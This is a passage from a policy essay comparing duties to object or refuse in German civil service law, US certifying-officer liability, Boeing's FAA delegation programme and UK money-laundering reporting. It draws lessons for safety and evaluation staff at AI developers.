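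### Orders that no German superior can confirm

Even after a superior confirms an order, an official doesn't have to obey it if it would violate human dignity, or if the conduct is a crime or regulatory offence and the official can recognise this. An official who obeys such an order remains responsible. A police officer told to humiliate a detainee must therefore refuse, even if several superiors have confirmed the order.

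A regulatory offence is a lesser breach that the state punishes with a fine, such as many violations of waste or traffic rules. Including these offences makes the exception much wider than one limited to serious crimes. A similar exception for AI staff would need to be as wide, because most of the new rules for AI developers rely on fines and civil penalties, not prison.

Many unlawful orders fall outside the exception. Approving a warehouse in the wrong zone may be unlawful without being an offence, so the building official must approve it if her superiors insist, even though she is responsible for the legality of what she does. The justification is that officials often disagree about the law, and the administration couldn't function if each of them could stop a decision until a court had settled the question. The warehouse's neighbours may also be able to challenge the permit in court,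 which could still overturn it. People at risk from an AI model usually can't challenge its release beforehand, which makes a duty to comply harder to defend at AI developers.

### A failed objection in the military counter-intelligence service

A recent case shows how exact an objection has to be. In December 2020 Germany's military counter-intelligence service temporarily banned its members from using BwMessenger, the armed forces' messaging app, and from registering with their pseudonymous work addresses. A professional soldier in the service had already registered. He sat on two staff councils, which represent employees, and used the app to read messages in two chat rooms for council members.

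Five days after the ban, he emailed that he couldn't comply and called the ban a considerable disadvantage and unequal treatment. The service replied within a week, confirmed the ban and explained how to delete his account. He kept the account until August 2022. The service then declared him a security risk, and he went to court, arguing that he had objected and that nobody had dealt with his objection.

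Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, ruled against him in *Feststellung eines Sicherheitsrisikos; Verweigerung der Befolgung der Nutzungsuntersagung des BwMessenger* (2025). The judges doubted that his email counted as an objection, because it expressed dissatisfaction but raised no legal concern specific enough for his superiors to check. Even if it did count, he had never taken the objection to the next-higher superior.

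A more basic problem with his objection was that the procedure in section 63 covers only orders that would make an official's own act unlawful. He thought the ban was unlawful because the service had not properly involved the staff council, but he didn't claim that staying off the app would be unlawful. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that officials should raise other doubts about an order's lawfulness or wisdom through the ordinary duty to advise their superiors, which doesn't shift any responsibility.

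Under the same rule, the head of evaluations could object to signing a false certificate, because the signature would be her own act. She couldn't use the procedure to object to a decision to halve her computing budget, even though the cut might damage the tests more. A duty for safety staff would have to cover such decisions explicitly.

The case is limited evidence about civil servants because the man was a soldier, to whom section 63 applies only through a reference in the Soldiers Act. The judges were also reviewing whether the service could still trust him, not punishing him for a bad objection. But the service treated his refusal to comply as a sign of unreliability, and the judges accepted this even though he had only read messages in two chat rooms. Someone with a better legal argument might reasonably conclude that complying first and complaining later is safer.

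### Why German officials may hold back

There appears to be no published count of how often German officials use the objection procedure. An objection normally stays in the file on the disputed matter, not in the official's personnel file, and usually only the official's superiors know about it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages suggest that this privacy helps officials overcome their reluctance to object, and that publicity could bring public hostility or hurt their careers.

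The research service considered whether the government could refuse to tell a member of parliament about objections by the heads of the highest federal authorities and their deputies. It concluded that the government could give the number of objections without affecting anyone's privacy. If an answer would identify the officials, the government would have to weigh their privacy against parliament's task of supervising the government, and could anonymise the answer or give it in a confidential committee. The service added that senior officials deserve less privacy protection than ordinary citizens because they must expect public scrutiny.

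A German superior who confirms a dubious order may never have to defend it publicly, unlike a British minister who signs a written direction. This privacy probably makes it easier for a junior official to object, but also for a superior to ignore the objection.

Objecting remains personally awkward because the official has to tell the immediate superior first. A bachelor's thesis by Dommel notes that superiors may take an objection as personal criticism. This is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible where the same superior also appraises the official.

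German civil servants have a major protection that staff at AI developers lack. The state normally appoints them for life, which protects them from arbitrary dismissal and secures their independence from the employer, according to *Grundlagen des öffentlichen Dienstrechts* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Tenure doesn't guarantee a promotion or an interesting post, and the government can send some of its most senior officials, such as state secretaries, into temporary retirement at any time. Still, the building official can displease the planning chief without risking her salary. The strictest duty to object falls on the public workers who are hardest to dismiss, because sections 63 and 36 don't apply to the many whom Germany employs under ordinary contracts.

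### The American certifying officer

American federal agencies generally pay a bill in two steps. A certifying officer confirms that the payment is correct and lawful, and a disbursing officer then sends the money. Section 3528 of title 31 of the United States Code, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 3528*, makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment under the fund that Congress provided.

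The officer must repay a payment if:

- it was illegal, improper or incorrect because of an inaccurate or misleading certificate;
- a law prohibited it; or
- it was not a legal obligation under the fund involved.

The Department of the Interior's manual notes that certifying officers, unlike disbursing officers, never hold public money. They become liable by certifying a payment.

Suppose an agency's director wants to spend $60,000 on staff training, using money that Congress provided only for building repairs, and the certifying officer certifies the payment. When an auditor finds the mistake, the officer owes the government $60,000, even though she gained nothing and the director insisted. The U.S. Treasury's *Job Aid 2*, a training document for certifying officers, explains that this liability is automatic. If she thinks it is unfair, she has to ask for relief afterwards.

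The statute allows relief on either of two grounds. The first is that she relied on official records and neither knew the correct information nor could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A payment based on a convincing forged invoice might qualify. The second is that the government incurred the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it. The training payment might qualify if the staff were trained and it broke only the general rule against using money for the wrong purpose.

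A superior's order to make the payment does not excuse an officer under either ground. If she suspected that the repair money was off limits and signed without asking anyone, she would also find it hard to show good faith. The agency can refuse relief if she hasn't tried hard enough to get the money back from the recipient. The government must settle her account within three years. After that, it may be unable to collect from her, but it can still pursue the recipient.

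### Asking for a ruling before the payment

A certifying officer who has doubts about a payment can request an advance decision under section 3529 from the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. The Comptroller General serves a fifteen-year term and doesn't report to the director who wants the payment made.

Such a ruling has an important advantage over the German procedure because it comes from someone with no interest in the training. The building official has to take her doubts to a superior, who may have approved the warehouse in the first place. The certifying officer doesn't have to win an argument with the director or accuse him of breaking the law. The ruling also comes before the government pays, so a mistaken doubt causes only a delay.

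In 1991, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally follows, rejected much of this arrangement. It concluded that the Comptroller General could not constitutionally relieve certifying officers of liability, because an officer of the legislative branch would then exercise executive power. It also concluded that an advance decision from the Comptroller General would not protect an officer who relied on it. Section 3528 still assigns the power to grant relief to the Comptroller General, and GAO has summarised the law the same way.

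According to the U.S. Treasury, certifying officers should now seek advance decisions from their own agency's general counsel and apply to the agency for relief from liability. The Justice Department said it would not sue an officer who obtained and followed that counsel's opinion. This is useful protection, and an agency lawyer may answer faster than an outside auditor. But the general counsel often works for the same leaders who want to make the payment. The agency can also pressure an officer to sign and later decide whether to relieve her of liability.

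An outside ruling may still help an officer who wants to resist. If the Comptroller General says the training payment is illegal, the officer has a strong reason not to certify it, and the director would have to explain why he disagreed. But she can't safely rely on a favourable ruling if her agency's lawyers haven't agreed.

### Who must object and what ends the dispute

German law explicitly requires an official to speak up, whereas section 3528 makes the certifying officer pay if she approves an improper payment. She can meet that responsibility by refusing to sign, without reporting the director to anyone. The American rule also places responsibility on the few officials whose signatures release money. In Germany, each official who takes part in an unlawful decision may have to object separately, which catches more problems but can create a lot of paperwork.

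In Germany, a dispute ends within the hierarchy when the next superior confirms the order, and the official must then comply unless the order falls within the exceptions for offences and human dignity. The American statute lists no such exceptions, but a superior's confirmation doesn't remove the certifying officer's liability. The director can overrule her judgment about whether the training is worthwhile, but his written order wouldn't protect her if the payment were illegal. She may also have the separate protection given to federal employees who refuse an unlawful order. The director could look for another certifying officer, who would face the same liability.

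Personal liability can make officials too cautious. The certifying officer gains little from a successful training course but could owe $60,000 if the payment was illegal, so she has a reason to reject even payments that are probably lawful. An advance ruling reduces this problem by letting her approve a doubtful payment without risking her own money. The German official has less reason to be overcautious, because confirmation moves responsibility to her superior.

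Copying the American repayment rule for AI releases would make little sense. An evaluator might be able to repay $60,000 but not the cost of an epidemic, and nobody could reliably recover a dangerous model once strangers had copied it. The advance ruling is more useful, provided the person giving it is independent and can answer before the launch.

The German procedure would suit a conflict between two superiors like the one Devin Kim alleges at xAI. It would help the head of evaluations much less if the chief executive gave the order to certify, because only the board could then confirm or reverse it. An outside ruling would help her most in that case, especially if the board had already approved the launch date.

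## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

American certifying officers have some power over their directors because an agency needs their signature before it can pay. Some Boeing employees have a similar power over aircraft. Boeing pays them, but they work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they check whether the company's designs and finished planes comply with the rules. Like safety staff at an AI developer, they judge their own employer's product while colleagues wait to ship it. Some have refused to sign, and managers have repeatedly pressed them to change their minds.

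### How Organization Designation Authorization works

Congress first allowed the delegation of certification decisions in the 1920s. Under rules from 2005, a company with enough competence and integrity can apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A group of its employees, called the ODA unit, may then make findings and issue certificates for the FAA. Boeing received its first authorizations in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered, puts Boeing's unit at more than 1,000 people. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft.

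Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign a bracket that holds wiring inside a wing. They have to show, with calculations or tests, that the bracket meets the FAA's strength rules. A unit member then checks their work and either finds that the bracket complies or sends the work back. The design engineers can't make that finding themselves. Finished planes go through a similar process, because Boeing can't deliver one to an airline without an airworthiness certificate.

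The arrangement makes practical sense because the people who understand an aircraft's systems best usually work for its manufacturer, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough of them. The panel heard that experienced staff were also leaving the FAA's oversight teams.

When a unit member makes a finding, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority to do the work and prevent interference and conflicting duties from affecting it. But she may otherwise work as an ordinary Boeing engineer, helping the colleagues whose designs she will later have to judge. A manager who can't lawfully influence her findings may still write her appraisal, and Boeing decides her salary and promotions, and whom to furlough when orders fall.

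### Boeing's 2016 survey

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). More than 520 members took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once.

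The committee's summary doesn't reproduce the survey questions. It refers first to people who believed they had experienced undue pressure, and then to situations in which they perceived *potential* undue pressure. The second description could include a manager asking twice in one day when a drawing would be ready. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many members were told to approve an unsafe part. In their comments, members identified eight problems, including heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of representing the FAA while also advising Boeing as an expert.

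Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. A large minority still felt such pressure, which the reporting procedure was meant to address.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor played a central part in both. BloombergQuint reports that Boeing employees had approved the software's final design after a change made it significantly riskier. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that a Boeing employee with delegated authority had raised concerns internally in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that no adequate design change followed.

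The survey doesn't establish whether pressure explains either failure. The right to refuse to sign also doesn't ensure that an employee will inform the regulator, as the unreported concern illustrates. British finance law punishes some officers personally for a comparable failure to report.

### The South Carolina penalties and the 2020 Act

In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on unit members at its South Carolina plant or interfered with their work. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), managers allegedly pressed members to inspect an aircraft that wasn't ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. After a manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing allegedly declined to interview that "highly qualified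 manager" for a promotion.

More than $1 million of the proposed total was for how Boeing had structured the programme. The FAA evidently considered it a serious violation to put unit members in the wrong place in the hierarchy, and such a misplacement is easier to prove than a threat. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.2 million to settle the South Carolina allegations, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

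Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 and added section 44742 to title 49 of the United States Code. The section forbids supervisors at a manufacturer of large passenger or cargo aircraft from interfering with a unit member's delegated work. Interference means egregious conduct, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. Interference also includes other duties that conflict with the delegated work.

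A supervisor who interferes is personally liable to a civil penalty, but Congress tied the amount to the general maximum for individuals who break aviation rules, which appears to be only about $2,000 per violation. The FAA also keeps its other, far more important powers to penalise the company.

The act also requires unit members to promptly report interference to an office the company designates, which must investigate and inform the FAA. This comes closer to a personal duty to object than anything in SB 53. It is also relatively easy to comply with, because a member only has to show that somebody tried to influence her finding, not that the aircraft is dangerous. But the definition of interference seems to leave out subtler methods. A manager who politely asks a second member to sign after the first has refused, or quietly passes over the first for promotion, hasn't obviously harassed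 or threatened anyone.

### What unit members told the FAA in 2021

From May to July 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 Boeing employees in the programme, and 11 of them raised concerns. Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, a sample that small is consistent with about 20% to 50% of the whole unit having concerns. The result is not comparable with the 39% from 2016, because a concern need not involve undue pressure. The act was only a few months old, so the interviews are also weak evidence of whether it worked.

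According to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*, one employee described having to explain to a manager why they had refused to approve something. The employee indicated that the company then looked for someone else in the unit to approve it. Another said managers reacted with dismay when engineers found design faults that could delay deliveries.

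The meeting alone may have been harmless. A manager should be able to ask why a part fails, and a unit member who can't explain it may be wrong. Looking for another signer after one refuses is much worse, because a company with more than a thousand possible signers can probably find one who is less careful or more worried about promotion. If Boeing doesn't tell the second person about the first refusal, that person may sign in good faith.

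In August 2021, Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, wrote to Boeing that its structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He also wrote that the environment did not support the independence of the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, and the FAA planned to survey everyone in their unit, according to WTTW News' *US Examining Boeing's Treatment of Safety-Related Employees* (2021). That December, the Senate Commerce Committee (2021) sent the FAA similar complaints from whistleblowers, who said that unit members faced undue pressure to approve designs that might not comply.

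Aviation Week reports that the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years instead of the customary five and asked for specific improvements. One was to protect unit members from pressure, even when their concerns threatened a project's schedule or budget.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees for at least an hour each, reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had conducted. It published no percentage for undue pressure because its analysis was mostly qualitative. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

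Boeing had reorganised the unit by then, separating its administration from the design engineers and business units. The FAA's panel concluded that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, especially in decisions on salaries and furloughs. Some members said raising a concern had changed how their managers treated them or led to new assignments they had not requested. Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors, despite the new organisation chart.

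In Boeing's yearly audit of the engineers in its unit, the company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also help assess her work for the FAA. The supervisor could therefore describe an inconvenient refusal as poor performance. Evaluators at AI developers are exposed to the same tactic, as the American rules on retaliation show.

Boeing employees had been able to report concerns confidentially through an online portal called Speak Up since 2019, and an ombudsperson had advised unit members since 2022. But employees doubted that the portal would keep them anonymous and generally preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved the concerns that managers heard. It also learned that managers might have to investigate reports that came from their own reporting chain. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether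 its measures to protect the unit's decisions worked, but Boeing provided none.

Protecting independence also made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and led some people to treat a heated technical argument as interference. This is a serious objection to strict rules on pressure, because an unsafe design is easiest to fix when the person who will judge it can criticise an early draft, and she can't do that if both sides are afraid to talk. The panel recommended that Boeing make clear that unit members could mentor engineers without undue influence in either direction.

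In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing alone was responsible for 44 of them, and the FAA said it was tracking the completion of each.

### The 737 MAX that a unit member found non-compliant

On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. During that period, on January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA found hundreds of violations of quality rules at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and a supplier's factory in Kansas. It also alleged that Boeing presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates.

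One allegation was that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA didn't disclose whether the member gave in, whether someone else signed, what was wrong with the aircraft or how much of the total was for this allegation.

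Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. The payment became public only on September 2, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, whose report BNN Bloomberg published as *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). No public hearing established what had happened to the unit member.

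The FAA says its $3.1 million fine was the maximum the law allowed. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the Alaska Airlines incident, as saying that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He is probably right that Boeing can afford them, since $3.1 million is roughly what it took in every 25 minutes in 2024. The FAA announced no penalty for the employee who applied the pressure, and if that person was not a supervisor, the 2020 act's ban would not have covered them.

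The FAA's other measures were much more expensive for Boeing. After the door panel blew out, the FAA ordered inspections that grounded 171 aircraft and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month until October 2025. Infobae reports that in July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to certify individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Unit members will now make more of these decisions without an FAA inspector repeating the check, so their ability to refuse matters more.

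### Why withholding a signature can work

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, raised safety objections although he had no authority to sign off on aircraft. In the summer of 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was making production unsafe, and he recommended stopping the line temporarily. Boeing kept increasing production. After he had retired and the first 737 MAX crash had occurred, he wrote to the chief executive, the general counsel and every member of the board. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the board never replied, and Boeing didn't slow production until April 2019, after the second crash.

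The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash, so his proposal might not have saved anyone. But he did nearly everything that De George's conditions require of an employee, and Boeing could ignore him because it didn't need his agreement to build the next plane. If a unit member won't sign for an aircraft, Boeing has to fix it, change her mind or find someone else with the authority to sign, even if she hasn't persuaded the board.

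An employee who refuses to certify an aircraft bases her refusal on a legal standard, so she can name the rule the aircraft fails and other engineers can check whether she is right. A manager can call her slow or pedantic, but he can't settle the matter by saying he is comfortable with the risk.

A unit member's power to refuse approval also depends on what the regulations require. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations when the FAA certified it. If they were right, a unit member who thought the flight-control software was dangerous might have had no rule on which to base a refusal. The House committee concluded that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice within five months. AI safety staff have the same problem with dangerous but lawful releases, and giving them the power to withhold approval would not solve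 it.

Her signature also has to be difficult to replace with another member's. Boeing could make asking a second member to sign much less useful by attaching every refusal, with its reasons, to the file that member sees. The second member could still disagree, but would have to do so knowingly and might later have to explain why.

Finally, the FAA must be willing to support her. FAA employees told the expert panel that the agency's managers had in some cases made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. The managers may sometimes have understood the rule better. But a member who has resisted her employer for weeks will be less inclined to do it again if the regulator sides with Boeing without asking for her reasons.

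### What AI safety staff lack

The head of evaluations at an AI developer has only part of what a Boeing unit member can rely on. Aviation rules specify what load a part must bear, but the European standard for evaluations is vague, and in California her employer writes the safety framework that it must follow.

The law doesn't require her signature. If she refuses to certify the tests, the chief executive can publish the risk report without anyone's certificate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployments, but only under company policy, and the people who run the tests don't have that power.

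A safety employee at an AI developer also has no regulator that must give permission before launch. European and Californian officials can seek penalties, but normally only after a developer has done something wrong. The FAA can withhold a certificate while the aircraft is still in the factory, and it can ground aircraft that airlines already fly.

The law also gives a unit member a status separate from her employer when she makes a finding. No equivalent rule covers AI evaluators. If an evaluator concludes that she "could not rule out" a danger, that is an internal opinion, and the company can edit it, subject to the laws on false statements.

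A required signature would probably be the most useful addition, but it would do little unless a regulator checked for it before release. Delegation like Boeing's would also leave the developer in control of the evaluator's salary and career. Outside evaluators could avoid that problem, but only if the developer didn't choose and pay them.

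## Money laundering reporting officers in British finance

British banks must appoint a nominated officer, who has to report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency, which fights organised crime. A Boeing unit member, by contrast, can withhold her signature without telling the regulator what worries her. A nominated officer who fails to report can go to prison, even if her employer told her not to report. Financial regulators can also fine or ban the senior staff who run a bank's controls. Critics object that such penalties make officers report too much and let companies blame a subordinate for their own neglect.

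### From the bank counter to the National Crime Agency

Suppose a café has been shut for refurbishment since March, but its owner still pays £9,000 in cash into his account every week. A cashier at his bank thinks this is odd. Under section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, she commits an offence if she suspects money laundering, or has reasonable grounds to, and doesn't pass on what she knows as soon as practicable. She can meet this duty by telling either the bank's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency. She has a defence if she suspected nothing and the bank never gave her the required training.

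A branch manager shouldn't be able to stop an employee's report from reaching the money laundering reporting officer. Guidance from 2005, archived in the PRA Rulebook, let firms have staff consult a line manager first, but firms could not use that step to keep suspicions from the reporting officer.

The nominated officer then compares the cashier's report with what else the bank knows. If the owner has been running a market stall during the building work and the takings fit, she can close the case. If she still suspects him, she must report him. The Court of Appeal set a low threshold for suspicion in *R v Da Silva* (2006), holding that it means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist.

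The money laundering reporting officer alone decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency (NCA). According to JMLSG (2026), a group of British financial trade associations that writes guidance on money laundering, she must be free to contact the NCA on her own authority. ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, a guide for accountants, recommends that the officer be able to report "without reference to another person".

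The officer can also ask the NCA whether a payment may go ahead. If the café owner wants to send £60,000 to a solicitor to buy a flat, bank staff who make the payment could be guilty of money laundering, which carries up to 14 years in prison. The NCA has seven working days to refuse consent, and the bank may treat silence as consent. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. The payment therefore waits while an outside agency considers it, whereas Anthropic's policy lets a launch go ahead while the company investigates a complaint.

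### Why an order not to report is no defence

Section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* creates a separate offence for nominated officers in banks and other regulated businesses. An officer commits it if:

1. she knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to;
2. the information came to her through an internal report;
3. it identifies the person or the whereabouts of the money, or she could be expected to think it would help to; and
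4. she doesn't report it to the NCA as soon as practicable.

The words "reasonable grounds" mean that the reporting officer can be guilty even if she read the cashier's report carelessly and so suspected nothing. The maximum sentence, set out in the act's section on *Penalties*, is five years in prison, a fine or both.

The act gives her a defence if she has a reasonable excuse. It also excludes some laundering abroad that is lawful where it happens, and cases where the grounds for suspicion come only from certain immigration or benefit checks. A court must consider whether she followed Treasury-approved guidance.

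Suppose the head of retail banking tells her to drop the matter because the café owner is a good customer. An employer's instruction isn't among the defences, and a court is very unlikely to accept it as a reasonable excuse, since any bank could then cancel the duty by telling its officer not to report. She also wouldn't be breaking her employment contract by reporting, because the instruction would be unlawful. Nobody at a bank can take over the nominated officer's responsibility for reporting a crime, whereas a minister's written direction can relieve an accounting officer of responsibility for poor value for money.

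### The Senior Managers Regime

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, requires banks to appoint a money laundering reporting officer, usually also the nominated officer, to oversee their controls against money laundering. The post falls under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Parliament created the regime because, after the 2008 financial crisis, many senior bankers had escaped blame by saying they hadn't known what was happening or that a committee had decided.

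A bank must get the FCA's approval for a named person before they start work as reporting officer. JMLSG notes that a deputy can fill in for up to 12 weeks without approval. The bank must also submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the senior manager is in charge of. If a control later fails, the regulator can look up who was responsible for it.

A regulator can punish a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator must prove all three. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it changed the law before that rule took effect.

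The test is whether the manager took reasonable steps, whatever the outcome. A reporting officer who asked for three more analysts, was refused, and told the board which checks would lapse may have met it even if a criminal then laundered money through the firm. The same test would suit decisions about AI releases, which are just as hard to judge by their outcomes. But it also rewards managers for writing memos, some of which will protect only the people who wrote them.

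The FCA also requires the firm to give the reporting officer enough authority, independence, information and resources to do the job, and to make a director or senior manager responsible for the money laundering controls as a whole. The reporting officer can hold both posts, which makes it easier for a small bank to leave everything to one person.

In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation of the regime. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, because firms have a reason to give their own supervisor positive answers.

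### Steven Smith at Sonali Bank

Sonali Bank (UK) served Britain's Bangladeshi community from six branches. After the regulator found serious faults in its money laundering controls in 2010, the bank listed 19 things to put right. Nine were still outstanding when Steven Smith became its reporting officer in February 2011. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) covers his conduct from then until July 2014 and applies the rules that preceded the Senior Managers Regime.

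Smith kept reassuring people who should have been worried. In his annual reports he repeatedly called the small number of suspicions that staff sent him "surprising", but he never investigated why it was so low. When a board member asked about it in January 2013, he replied that branch staff were fully aware of their responsibilities. The bank later reviewed its files and a sample of transfers, and submitted 243 more reports. In December 2013 internal auditors found faults in 83% of a sample of 35 trade finance files. Smith's next annual report mentioned a problem with how many files the bank checked and how often, but not the faults in the files.

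He also assumed that his daily monitoring reports covered both of the bank's systems for sending money abroad, but they covered only one.

Smith was overworked. He was also the compliance officer and the data protection officer, did some company secretarial work, and took the minutes at board and audit committee meetings that could last a whole day. By August 2013 his department had reviewed 17 of the 75 trade finance files that the bank's procedures required. For three years he recommended that he visit the branches regularly, but he didn't have time to go. The FCA accepted that he "suffered from a serious lack of management support".

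But he said in his annual reports for 2011 and 2012 that his resources were appropriate. In March 2013 the bank let him recruit someone, and he took until January 2014 to do it.

The FCA listed what a reporting officer without support can do:

- report concerns robustly to senior management and keep a record;
- go to the board, or to its risk or audit committee;
- alert the internal or external auditors;
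- ask for independent expert advice;
- set out the concerns fully in the annual report; or
- tell the FCA, in confidence if necessary.

None of these steps would have required him to resign or speak to a journalist. The FCA concluded that he had taken none of them, which seems slightly unfair because, by its own account, he reported several deficiencies to the audit committee in December 2011. However, he said nothing when the subject came up at a later board meeting.

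The FCA fined him £17,900 and banned him from working as a reporting officer or head of compliance at any regulated firm. He settled early, which reduced the fine from £25,600 and meant that no tribunal tested the findings. The notice doesn't suggest that anyone ordered him to hide anything, and he was not prosecuted under section 331. The FCA punished him for running his department badly and for not telling the board. A head of evaluations who told her board that testing was complete, when her team had run only three of its five tests, would have made much the same mistake.

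### Whether personal liability causes over-reporting

A nominated officer who fails to report a launderer risks prison. If she reports an innocent café owner, he may have his payment blocked and never learn why, but she loses nothing. She therefore has good reason to report when in doubt. If every officer does this, investigators have to search for serious cases among many trivial ones.

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* record 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, or nearly 2,400 a day. Banking accounted for about 85% of them. Ten years earlier the annual total was about 382,000. In 2019 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, criticised the large number of low-quality reports and recommended better guidance on what counts as suspicion.

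Some reports are clearly useful. The NCA received 57,666 requests for consent in the same year, and the authorities denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million as a result, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter item for insolvency practitioners. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* adds that the requests led to 2,048 measures such as freezing orders, or about one for every 28 requests, and that a single request accounted for more than £103 million. Requests that led to no measure weren't necessarily mistakes, since the law requires only suspicion and a report may help an investigation years later. The government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* appears to link suspicious activity reports to 36% of the value of assets denied to criminals in the year to March 2023.

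It is harder to show that fear of prison explains the number of reports. The offence of failing to report has carried the same maximum sentence since 2003, so the penalty alone can't explain why reports have more than doubled since 2015. Prosecutors had seldom used section 330 by June 2021, according to Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021). Under new guidance, they could then charge someone even without enough evidence that laundering had taken place or been planned, which may have made officers more nervous. The growth of online payments, automated monitoring and large fines for banks with weak controls could also have contributed to the increase.

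Other professions face the same criminal penalties and report very little. In the year to March 2025, solicitors filed about 2,200 reports, estate and letting agents 890, and firms that set up trusts and companies 176. Lawyers are exempt from reporting legally privileged information, and none of these businesses handles nearly as many transactions as a bank. Still, in *SAR struck*, Paley complains that the overall volume is "unwieldily high" and that some sectors are glaringly underrepresented. Sonali's staff also had a legal duty to report, but reported far too little because many of them didn't recognise suspicious transactions.

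Personal liability probably causes some defensive reporting, but nobody can say how much, because no comparable group of British banks operates without such liability. The problem would be smaller at AI developers. A frontier developer releases perhaps a dozen models a year, so a regulator could read a report on each one, even if some of the reports were unnecessary. Delays would be a bigger problem if every report automatically stopped a launch.

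### Whether it punishes the subordinate for the company's neglect

Smith's case looks like scapegoating. The bank gave him several jobs and too few staff, and he lost his career in compliance when the controls failed. If companies expect regulators to blame the reporting officer, they have less reason to support that officer properly, and sensible people will be reluctant to take the post.

The FCA also fined the bank £3,250,600 and stopped it from accepting deposits from new customers for more than five months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA fines Sonali Bank (UK) Limited and its former MLRO*. The fine was about a third of the bank's annual turnover. The FCA later publicly censured Mohammad Prodhan, who had been chief executive for part of Smith's time there, partly for failing to oversee and resource the reporting officer properly.

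However, the FCA fined Smith but not Prodhan, the chief executive who had under-resourced him. Two years after Smith's penalty, it proposed to fine Prodhan £76,400, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sonali Bank (UK) Ltd* (2018). In the end it censured him instead. There may have been good reasons for this in Prodhan's case, but other reporting officers will have noticed the result.

It was still reasonable to hold Smith responsible for what he told the board. He couldn't hire staff without permission, but he could have written that his resources were inadequate. If the directors had then ignored him, the blame would have been mostly theirs. Personal liability seems fair for things the employee controls, such as the accuracy of a report, but not for a budget that somebody else sets.

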